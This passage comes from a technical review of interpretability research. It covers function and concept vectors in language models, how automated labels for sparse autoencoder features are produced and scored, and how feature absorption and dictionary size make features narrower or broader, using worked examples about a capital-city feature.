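Vectors that are nearly perpendicular can also share a component. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and that all the different parts are perpendicular to one another. Two vectors for the same concept in different formats then have a cosine similarity of 1/10, and two vectors for different concepts in the same format have a similarity of 9/10. These values are close to the reported ones, even though the vectors for the same concept have identical concept parts. The shared concept would be easy to miss in this example,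 although Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept should be detectable by cosine similarity.

The steering results show the same mixture of concept and format. The researchers used prompts that combined antonym examples with English-to-French translations and ended with a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows what antonym vectors from each format promoted most, in percentage points.

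| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | beginnings of French antonyms (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Across concepts, function vectors usually had larger effects when the prompt formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when they didn't. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts. These vectors seem to carry a general signal for foreign text, like the executor that Kharlapenko and colleagues found for translation from English.

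Concept vectors are much worse than function vectors at starting a task. In the 2025 paper, they gave the two Llama models accuracies of 14% and 2% on prompts without examples, against about 50% and 58% with function vectors. In the 2026 experiments, moving head outputs from one prompt format to another still identified function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads. Llama could also represent the right concept while giving a wrong answer. So the model's most abstract representation of a task may not be the one that determines its answers.

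Some tasks may have no such representation. The 2025 paper looked for heads that encode "previous" and "next" in both familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and made-up sequences. No head scored above 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for concepts such as antonyms. The larger model was still correct on 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the made-up sequences.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a task and function vectors execute it, or that concept vectors may belong to an independent backup mechanism. The first suggestion only loosely resembles Kharlapenko and colleagues' division of features into task detection and task execution. Concept and function vectors both come from the token just before the answer, whereas task-detection features fire on the answers in the examples. Ablating the detection features also weakened the execution features, while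 concept-vector heads showed no comparable effect.

### When and where the representation forms

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that a vector's effect depends on its position in the prompt. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 with prompts that marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They copied the activation at each of these format tokens into the same position in a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would then do the task. It usually did when they copied the activation at the colon just before the answer, but accuracy was close to zero for most tasks at the other format tokens.

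Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the activations at nearly any format token after the first complete example. It could also do this for a set of tasks with shared vocabulary, so it was not just relying on differences in wording. Information identifying the task is therefore present almost throughout the prompt, but a vector that can make the model do the task appears mainly when the model is about to answer.

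The persistent information is unlikely to come from features like Kharlapenko and colleagues' detectors, which were almost completely inactive on arrows and newlines, though that result is from an older Gemma model. The information also may not affect the answer, since a classifier can use information that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues did not test the answer tokens, where the detectors fire.

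The vectors at the last colon generally improved with more examples. The exceptions were two tasks that involve counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned these tasks from examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached that way. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the vector represented only the first, and representations of the later ones formed at the commas before their answers. Li and colleagues point out that their method copies one token at one layer, so it would miss a representation spread over several.

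In a real language model, Dong and colleagues found that each answer token at layer 10 drew mainly on its own input-answer pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the answer tokens, and inserting the task vector worked best at layer 13. If this pattern holds more widely, it suggests that the answer tokens contain information about the inputs before that information reaches the arrow and the task vector forms.

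### What features from these vectors can represent

If a task vector selects a procedure, one of its features might represent the rule. The vectors for choosing the first and last elements of a list are a good test, since steering with the right feature should make the model switch from one element to the other. If no single feature does this, a combination of features may represent the rule, and labelling features one at a time would not reveal it.

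If a task vector carries mostly the kind of answer, its features should look like the executor features for place names and "-ing" forms. Under the linear account, the task vector for capitals should also contain features for the task's inputs, such as countries. Task vector cleaning would remove these input features unless they improved the answers, so a search for them should use the original vector.

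Format is a separate problem because Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted and cleaned their vectors on open-ended prompts with arrows, which favours features that are useful in that format. The antonym executor also fires in ordinary prose, so it isn't tied to arrows, but it might still be inactive when a multiple-choice question asks for an opposite. If the format part of a vector is as large as in the example above, most of the vector's length could come from features unrelated to opposites. Both formats could then share the same antonym feature even though their function vectors are perpendicular, and an SAE could reveal that feature where cosine similarity does not.

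None of this shows what the detectors represent, because they fire on answer tokens, not arrow tokens. If answer tokens already combine an input with its answer, the activation where the capital detector fires contains the information needed for a country-capital feature. The detector may still respond only to capitals, because an SAE can represent the relation in other features or fail to reconstruct it.

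## How features get their labels, and why labels come out too narrow or too broad

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, far too many for people to study one by one, so language models write most of the labels in public collections such as Neuronpedia. Each label is only a short phrase. A capital-city feature might be labelled "Paris" or "names of capital cities", depending as much on the texts the labelling model was given as on the feature itself.

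### From activations to a label

Researchers first automated labelling for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues showed GPT-4 texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active and had it write a short explanation of the pattern. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. It has four steps:

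1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires, mark the tokens where it fires and list its activations.
3. Have a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a concise description of what the excerpts have in common.
4. Give a model this description and some new excerpts, and have it predict where the feature fires.

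The first three steps limit which labels are possible. A feature that rarely fires leaves few excerpts to describe. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of features never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. A feature for correct country-capital pairs could easily be among them. The short excerpts also limit the labels, because an article may establish its topic long before it mentions a capital. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on features that depend on distant text.

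In step 3, the labelling model is shown only where the feature fires. If its label also said how the language model uses the feature, as the task-state reading does, that part would be a guess.

### What the scores reward

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The test texts are usually a mix of random texts and those that activate the feature most strongly. EleutherAI, the research group behind the four-step pipeline, pointed out in a 2024 blog post that simulation favours recall over precision. For example, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still score well on the "don't stop" feature, since few of the test texts will contain "stop" in any other phrase.

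Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a model reads the label and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on them. For a capital-city feature, a detection item might be "the museums of Paris open late". A fuzzing item might be the same text with "museums" marked, which the model should reject.

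A label therefore scores well on fuzzing if it identifies the right words, and on detection if it identifies the right contexts. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires mostly on "is" in certain sentences. Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label was specific enough to identify a marked "is", but too vague about context to predict which sentences would activate the feature.

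A gap like this is easiest to see for common words, which also appear in random text, and harder to see for the names of capital cities, which are rarer. If a feature fired on a capital's name only where the context required one, the label "capital cities" would score highly on fuzzing. It would also score highly on detection, unless the excerpts where the feature didn't fire happened to name capitals.

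Real labels had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels had a median of 0.51 on each, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well the labels for 81 features fitted particular excerpts. These ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so fuzzing and detection do about as well as simulation by this standard. The researchers estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $3,600 by simulation, $680 by fuzzing and $590 by detection.

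A good score doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with baselines that keep some parts random. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. A label can therefore predict well where a feature fires even when training did little to shape the feature.

### One invented feature, three labels

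A labelling model can choose the wrong label and still get a perfect score, as an invented example shows. A collection of texts mentions capital cities 1,000 times, and a feature fires on 900 of these mentions and nowhere else. The capital appears beside its country's name in 50 of the 1,000 mentions, and the feature fires on 45 of those. Paris accounts for 200 of the 1,000 mentions, and the feature fires on 180 of them.

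The table gives the precision and recall of three labels, and their accuracy on two tests. Each test has equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and random texts where it doesn't. One test takes the firing texts only from the strongest activations, and the other takes them equally from every tenth of the activation range, ranked from weakest to strongest. The random texts contain no capitals.

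| Label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, strongest only | Accuracy, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital given with its country | 45/50 = 90% | 45/900 = 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Paris | 180/200 = 90% | 180/900 = 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Any capital | 900/1,000 = 90% | 900/900 = 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the feature's activation is 10 when the country is nearby and 6 when it isn't. The 40 strongest activations then all come from the 45 capitals beside their countries. A labelling model that sees only these will probably write "a capital given with its country", which describes a relation, even though the feature responds to the output class, capitals. If the test uses the same kind of text, this label and "any capital" will both score perfectly.

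When tested on texts from all activation levels, the narrow label gets only 105 of 200 items right. The 45 activations beside a country make up only half of the top tenth, so about 5 of the 100 texts on which the feature fires fit the label. The other 100 correct items are the random texts, which the label correctly excludes.

The label "Paris" can arise in the same way. If the feature fires slightly more strongly on Paris than on other capitals, the ten top texts will all be about Paris, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the feature tracks one city. Ten activations drawn at random would all be about Paris only about once in ten million samples (0.2¹⁰), so the label would rest entirely on a small difference in activation strength.

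### Sampling across activation levels

Paulo and colleagues compared labels for real features based only on top activations with labels based on the whole range of activations. The whole-range labels scored higher on average on fuzzing and detection. The top-only labels were better for ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but they missed many of its weaker activations.

A label based on one feature's top-activating texts described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label based on texts from the whole range of activations also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second label sounds less like a concept but fitted the feature better, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.93 against 0.74 on detection. The feature seems to respond at least partly to a string of letters, and its top activations happened to come from texts that used only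 one meaning.

Wider sampling can also make a label too broad. For another feature, the top texts led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The whole-range sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The weaker activations had apparently obscured the pattern.

Sampling excerpts across activation levels would correct the label "Paris" to "capital cities", but it couldn't distinguish the output-class reading from the task-state reading. Both readings predict that the feature fires on capitals in these excerpts. They make different predictions about which capitals it doesn't fire on, but the labelling model isn't given those examples.

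### Hard negatives

Negatives are texts on which a feature does not fire. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, because the word rarely appears in them.

Suppose a second invented feature fires on only 300 of the 1,000 capital mentions, all in contexts that call for a capital. The label "any capital" still has 100% recall, but its precision is 30%. If one text in 1,000 mentions a capital, 100 random negatives will usually include no capital mentions, and the label's accuracy will stay close to 100%. If all 100 negatives mention a capital, the label misclassifies them all and its accuracy falls to 50%. Negatives that resemble the texts that activate the feature are called hard negatives.

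EleutherAI proposed taking the test texts from features with similar directions. For a capital-city feature, these might be features for countries or large cities, so the texts would test whether the feature also activates on places that aren't capitals. But they might not include any capitals in unsuitable contexts.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for sentences that don't activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. This exposed biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also improved labels by writing them as separate components, so that one feature can have several meanings, and by exploring a tree of alternatives to revise them.

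This method could provide evidence against the output-class reading. If a capital detector responded to every capital, its close negatives would have to be about something else, such as Lyon or the French government. Close negatives about capitals would therefore suggest that the detector is sensitive to what the context calls for. But a context-sensitive feature might also be tracking country-capital pairs, so someone would still have to check which capitals it ignores. The search also needs a collection that contains the right sentences.

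An alternative is to write the texts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing labels for a feature and test them repeatedly on prompts designed to separate them. This produced better labels than a single pass did for features from Gemma 2 and other models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies a similar approach to features that seem to track reasoning. An agent could test the capital detector by comparing its responses to a list of capitals and a list of landmarks, but only if it had proposed both interpretations.

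EleutherAI also used a simpler test for features that seem to respond to single words. They put a token that activates the feature among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. In GPT-2, many features in early layers did. Random tokens don't set up the task of naming a capital, so a detector that still fired on "Paris" would fit the output-class reading much better than the task-state reading. If it didn't fire, the result would be harder to interpret, because random tokens could disrupt a feature for other reasons. EleutherAI applied the test only to features for which 20 or fewer different tokens accounted for most activations, and a feature for all the world's capitals would probably not meet that condition.

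A label must also be precise enough for a test to show that it is wrong. "Capitals and related geographical contexts" fits nearly every input that could separate the readings. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this vagueness by writing labels in a structured language. These labels were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, and were shorter and more consistent. The structured label for a capital would differ visibly from the one for a capital after its country, but a labelling model would still need contrasting texts to choose between them.

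### Labels based on what a feature does to the output

Some features are hard to interpret from the texts on which they fire. EleutherAI describes one that fires on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. The labelling model could not explain the feature until it was given the words the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". It then labelled the feature as one for female pronouns.

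*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of labeling features by their effect on the model's output. VocabProj applies the model's final layer to a feature's direction and lists the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts with the feature at a high activation and without it, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a label from the list.

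The researchers checked the labels against inputs and outputs separately:

- In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.
- In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts. The label passed if the judge picked the set from the right feature, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

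For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, labels from top activations passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. They did better than the other two on the input test. Combining the kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests.

The input test is poor at catching labels that are too narrow. All three labels for the first invented feature would pass, because sentences about Paris, or about France and Paris, activate it more than unrelated sentences do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify. Tian and colleagues measure how often a feature fires on new texts similar to its top examples, which is a finer measure but doesn't cover texts unlike those examples.

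Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top activations with labels from VocabProj for 100 features, using only labels that passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One such feature fires on texts about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to represent concepts such as trade wars and bidding wars. In another 23%, the VocabProj label was more general than the top-activation label, and in the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation.

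The 23% with a more general output label are consistent with Kharlapenko and colleagues' suggestion that task features encode tasks "in a broader sense". But these labels may be general only because the model that wrote them was given a list of promoted tokens without context.

Output labels suit execution features better than detectors. For capital feature 16315 in Gemma 2 2B, a list of promoted tokens could show whether "name a city" fits better than "name a capital". A list of capitals from the layer 11 detector would be harder to interpret, because the feature could produce it whether it detects capitals or encodes the task of naming them. Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, so a direction that marks a token as a capital may also score highly for capital names. TokenChange runs the model, but random texts contain few places where a capital would fit.

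Paulo and colleagues' intervention score has the same limitation. It measures how much more likely a label becomes to a scoring model that has read text written under steering:

score = average of [log P(label, given steered text) − log P(label, given ordinary text)]

Text full of capital cities would make the label "capital cities" more likely whether the feature represented the class or the task. The intervention score is still useful for finding features that the other scores miss. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of these features makes the model write about reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern.

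Output-based labels can also help with features that never fire on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B with prompts built from the features' output labels and token lists. This worked for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A feature for correct country-capital pairs could also be inactive on web text, but activating it would require a prompt that contained both halves of a pair.

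### Labels from a feature's weights

Liu and Deng compare a feature's weights with the model's word vectors, without using any text. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, if the model represents those tokens similarly, and if the feature's scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model met all three conditions.

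They checked the result by ablation in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a comparable feature that failed the conditions changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The weights therefore predict a real effect on the output.

The spelling condition favours narrow features, though. A feature for Paris might have "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS" among its top tokens and pass easily. A feature for capitals would have names like "Lima", "Tokyo" and "Nairobi", whose spellings have little in common, so it could represent the class perfectly and still not count as semantic.

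Liu and Deng also ablated features whose directions should make a token attract attention from later tokens. Ablating these features changed that attention by a median of 9 to 37 times as much as ablating comparable features did. If a capital detector had this property, it would support the task-state reading's claim about use, but a model could also attend to capitals because they are capitals. The comparison with word vectors can't settle the question either, because it scores each word without the words before it.

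*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a feature's direction. The method adds the direction to a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt, and trains the model's later layers to write the feature's label. The main version uses Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 Neuronpedia labels selected for quality. On features not seen in training, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of a general sample and 56.1% of a sample with stricter quality requirements. Agreement was 80.5% for 200 features from the start of the dictionary that met the stricter requirements. Without the training, agreement was at most 2.5% on any of these sets.

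Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is an imperfect measure because those labels may be wrong. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever". The feature fires most strongly on the word "forever" in varied contexts, so the narrower label seems better. Neuronpedia labels another feature "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and SAEVerbalizer labels it "lively atmosphere". That feature always fires most strongly on the word "lively", including in texts about debates and music, so both labels may be too broad. Meng and colleagues warn that their model may reproduce errors in the labels it learned from.

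SAEVerbalizer can't distinguish between the two readings of the capital detector, because it receives only the feature's direction. Whether a feature fires depends on its encoder weights and threshold. Two features could have the same direction even if one fires on every capital and the other fires only on capitals in a suitable context. SAEVerbalizer would have no basis for giving them different labels.

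### Comparing labels from several models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, combined automatic labels with human judgement. For each of 16,384 features in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, they collected labels from three language models and scored each label by fuzzing, detection and its similarity in meaning to the texts. Three experts then used an interface that displayed the labels, the scores and 20 texts from four levels of activation. They sorted features into five categories:

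- The label explains the feature well.
- The label misses a pattern in the wording.
- The label misses a pattern in the context.
- The feature fires on texts with no coherent pattern.
- Two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

Each expert assigned final categories to only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51% of features had good labels, and most of the others showed no coherent pattern.

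Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them labelled with the help of a language model. Sorting by scores alone misclassified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. The experts were much better at recognising incoherent features, but the classifier was unreliable. On a combined measure of accuracy across the five categories, where 1 is perfect, individual experts' results reached 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.36 for scores alone. Pooling all three experts' judgements raised this to 0.62. The estimated shares are therefore rough, and the reference set is one researcher's interpretation.

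A label can be hard to correct by looking at a single feature. For example, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", while another fires only on "state". Each label looked accurate by itself, and an expert saw the gap only after reading the two sets of texts together. The first invented feature could have a similar gap. If most of the 100 capitals it doesn't fire on were the same city, another feature might cover that city, and the best label would be "capitals except that one".

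Agreement between labelling models is also limited evidence, because three models given texts about Paris will probably all produce the label "Paris". One expert read the models' shared descriptions before the texts, and later changed three judgements in ways that Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring.

One DECODE category could raise the question of whether a feature encodes a task state. If every capital in the 20 texts appeared where the context called for one, an expert might decide that the label "capital cities" missed a pattern in the context. But a feature that responds to all capitals could produce the same 20 texts by chance, and each expert assigned this category by hand only two or three times. DECODE also doesn't test how a feature affects the output, and Kim and colleagues note that features best described by their effects may need their own category. Without one, an execution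 feature could look incoherent.

One of the experts wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature fired, to answer questions they could not answer from the 20 fixed texts.

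## How autoencoder training makes features narrower or broader

When tested on new text, a feature labelled "capital cities" might fire on Lima, Tokyo and Nairobi but not on Paris. The label would still be a fair summary. Training an SAE to keep few features active at a time can cause this gap, even if the model treats Paris like any other capital.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a large SAE uses several narrow features for a concept that a smaller SAE covers with one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE in which one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because both features are easy to recognise and together they cover "starts with L". A capital-city feature might split into one for European capitals and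 one for the rest. The country detector whose passages all named European countries could be part of such a split, as could the journalist feature.

In feature absorption, a general feature looks complete but fails to fire on some members of its class. A more specific feature, whose direction includes the general feature's direction, fires on them instead. If a feature labeled "capital cities" doesn't fire on Paris, a reader can't tell from the label, whereas a reader who sees "European capitals" knows to look for other capitals in other features.

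### Why a gap at Paris lowers the training loss

Suppose the model's activation is c on most capitals and c + p on Paris, where c stands for "capital city" and p for whatever is specific to Paris. The vectors c and p are perpendicular and have length 1. A text sample mentions capitals 1,000 times, including 200 mentions of Paris.

An SAE could represent this with a capital feature, whose encoder weights and direction are both c, and a Paris feature, whose encoder weights and direction are both p. Both features have an activation of 1 on Paris, and their directions add up to c + p.

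With absorption, the capital feature's encoder weights are c − p, and the Paris feature's direction is p + c. On Lima, the capital feature's activation is (c − p) · c = 1, as before. On Paris, it is (c − p) · (c + p) = 1 − 1 = 0. The Paris feature's activation on Paris is still 1, and its direction now supplies both c and p in the reconstruction.

| | Capital feature on Lima | Capital feature on Paris | Paris feature on Paris | Total activation over 1,000 mentions |
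|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 800 + 400 = 1,200 |
| With absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 800 + 200 = 1,000 |

Both versions reconstruct every activation exactly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the version with the gap. The totals are the same if the penalty counts active features instead of summing their activations.

Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. If a is the share of tokens on which the specific and general concepts occur together, b is the share on which the general one occurs alone, and δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), then

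sparsity cost = a(2 − δ) + b

In the example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, so the penalty falls from 1.2 to 1.0 per mention. The proof allows the Paris direction to be longer than the others. If the SAE keeps all directions at length 1, the Paris feature needs an activation of about 1.41, and the total penalty is 1,083, which is still less than 1,200.

The saving is proportional to a, so it is largest for specific concepts that occur often. A capital-city feature is therefore more likely to stay inactive on Paris than on Bujumbura, if the SAE has a separate Paris feature.

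Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on artificial activations generated from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. They then changed the data so that one direction occurred only alongside a second, more general one. The feature for the general direction stopped firing whenever the specific direction was present, while the two unrelated features were unaffected.

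Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the specific direction occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature's activation was then 0.67 when both directions were present and 1.00 when the general direction occurred alone. This may be closer to how Paris behaves in real text, since the word sometimes refers to a town in Texas or a person.

### What a gap does to tests of a task detector

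Absorption could mislead someone testing what a capital detector tracks. If absorption keeps the detector from firing on Paris, it will not fire on "Eiffel Tower → Paris" in a list of landmarks. This looks like evidence against the output-class reading, even if the detector fires on every other capital in any context. A tester should therefore use several capitals, and the same ones in each context.

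Partial absorption could even make a feature look sensitive to context. Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general direction while the specific one was present. The general feature had an activation of 0.22 when its direction was at full strength, and did not fire at three quarters of full strength. If the model represents "capital" more strongly in "the capital, Paris" than in "the museums of Paris", the detector could fire on the first phrase and not on the second, as a task-state feature might. With Lima, the same difference in strength would probably only make the detector fire somewhat less strongly.

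The specific feature might also detect correct country-capital pairs. If it absorbed the general capital feature, the general feature would not activate in few-shot prompts, where researchers look for task detectors. They would find the pair feature instead and might conclude that the model detects the relation. The layer 11 capital detector matters in few-shot prompts, so no feature in its SAE can have absorbed it completely there, but this might differ in an SAE of another size.

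### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by studying the first letters of words. Every word has a known first letter, so missed cases are easy to count. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the model's activations at the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, and found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

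No SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few features active at a time, the letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With more features active, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more wrong ones. A feature for the same concept in the same model can therefore be too narrow or too broad, depending on how sparse the SAE is trained to be.

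Feature 6510 in layer 3 appears to detect words that start with "s". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of "s" words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, feature 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of 6510's. However, its activation on "short" is about five times as large as 6510's activations on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated 1085, the model became much less confident of the right letter, and no other feature had nearly as large an effect. After they removed the part of 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, ablating the feature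 had no significant effect. The model therefore uses "starts with S" for this word, but the SAE stores it in the feature for "short".

To measure how common this is, they counted cases in which the probe gets a word right but none of the features for the letter activate, and a single other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, and no combination of width and sparsity eliminated it.

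The absorption count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also can't cover layers after 17. By then attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablating features at the word has little effect. But spelling is an unusual property, because it attaches to the token itself, and almost any feature for a single word implies a first letter. Absorption may be less common for concepts that fewer specific features imply, such as being a capital city.

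### How often features fire on similar texts

Tian and colleagues used a broader measure of missed cases that doesn't require a list of concepts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the 15 snippets they had collected for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it for new texts that kept what the snippets had in common and varied only what the snippets varied. They then ran ten new texts for each feature through the original model. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires.

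The feature's label was deliberately left out of the instructions. In early trials, adding automatically written labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general and imprecise. Without a label, a low score can't result from a bad description.

Most features in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features scored well. But of 1,347 features that a standard automated test rated easy to interpret, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the newly generated texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. To check that the texts were suitable, people compared some of them with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

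Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on how many features were active at a time. With about a million features, it was between 0.85 and 0.87, so the share of similar texts that a feature misses roughly doubled. Adjusting for how often features fire did not change the trend. At any width, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, which fits the results on first letters.

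Even with an average sensitivity of 0.93, features can have important gaps. If one in ten of the generated texts about capitals mentions Paris, a feature that fires on every capital except Paris will have a sensitivity of about 0.9, and the score won't show that all the misses involve the same city.

The study also provides little evidence about features that depend on a long context, as a task-state feature would. Tian and colleagues cut each feature's snippets to about 20 tokens and excluded features that then fired on fewer than 90% of them. A feature that needs several earlier lines of a few-shot prompt would probably have failed this test. Together with the removal of rare features, the test excluded 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest.

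### Dictionary size

The difference between small and large SAEs is less orderly than broad features splitting into narrower versions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

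In experiments that added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented. Features whose directions were unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. A small SAE can therefore lack a concept entirely, so failing to find a task feature in one is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the task.

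Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a single feature for "blue square" is active than when separate features for "blue" and "square" are. To look for such combinations in real SAEs, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

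A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could produce a feature that looks like a task detector by combining concepts that the model represents separately. For example, if a model has separate representations of "capital city" and "last word of an example", a large SAE might combine them into a feature that fires only when a capital completes an example. This feature would not fire on capitals in travel articles, so it would seem to encode the whole task, even though the model would have no separate representation of the task. A smaller SAE trained on the same model might learn only a general feature for capitals.

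In a limited comparison of SAE sizes, Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned task vectors from Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, then steered the model with each remaining feature. The larger SAE seemed to leave more features with a strong effect on a task. We would expect this if one execution feature had split into several, but they point out that their sparsity penalty during cleaning may have been too low, in which case a higher penalty might have removed the extra features. The execution features were about as task-specific as those in Gemma 1.

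The comparison does not include detectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not try different sparsity penalties when they trained their SAEs for Gemma 1 2B, the model the capital detector comes from, so we don't know whether a sparser or denser SAE would contain the same detector, a narrower one or one with gaps. Their results for Gemma 2 2B suggest that sparsity matters, since cleaning worked better with SAEs that allow more active features.

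Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and recommend trying several. The breadth of a task detector therefore depends partly on the SAE. If a capital-city feature fires on the same range of inputs in SAEs of several widths and sparsities, that range probably reflects something in the model. There isn't enough evidence to claim that "the model has a capital-city feature" if the range changes from one SAE to the next.

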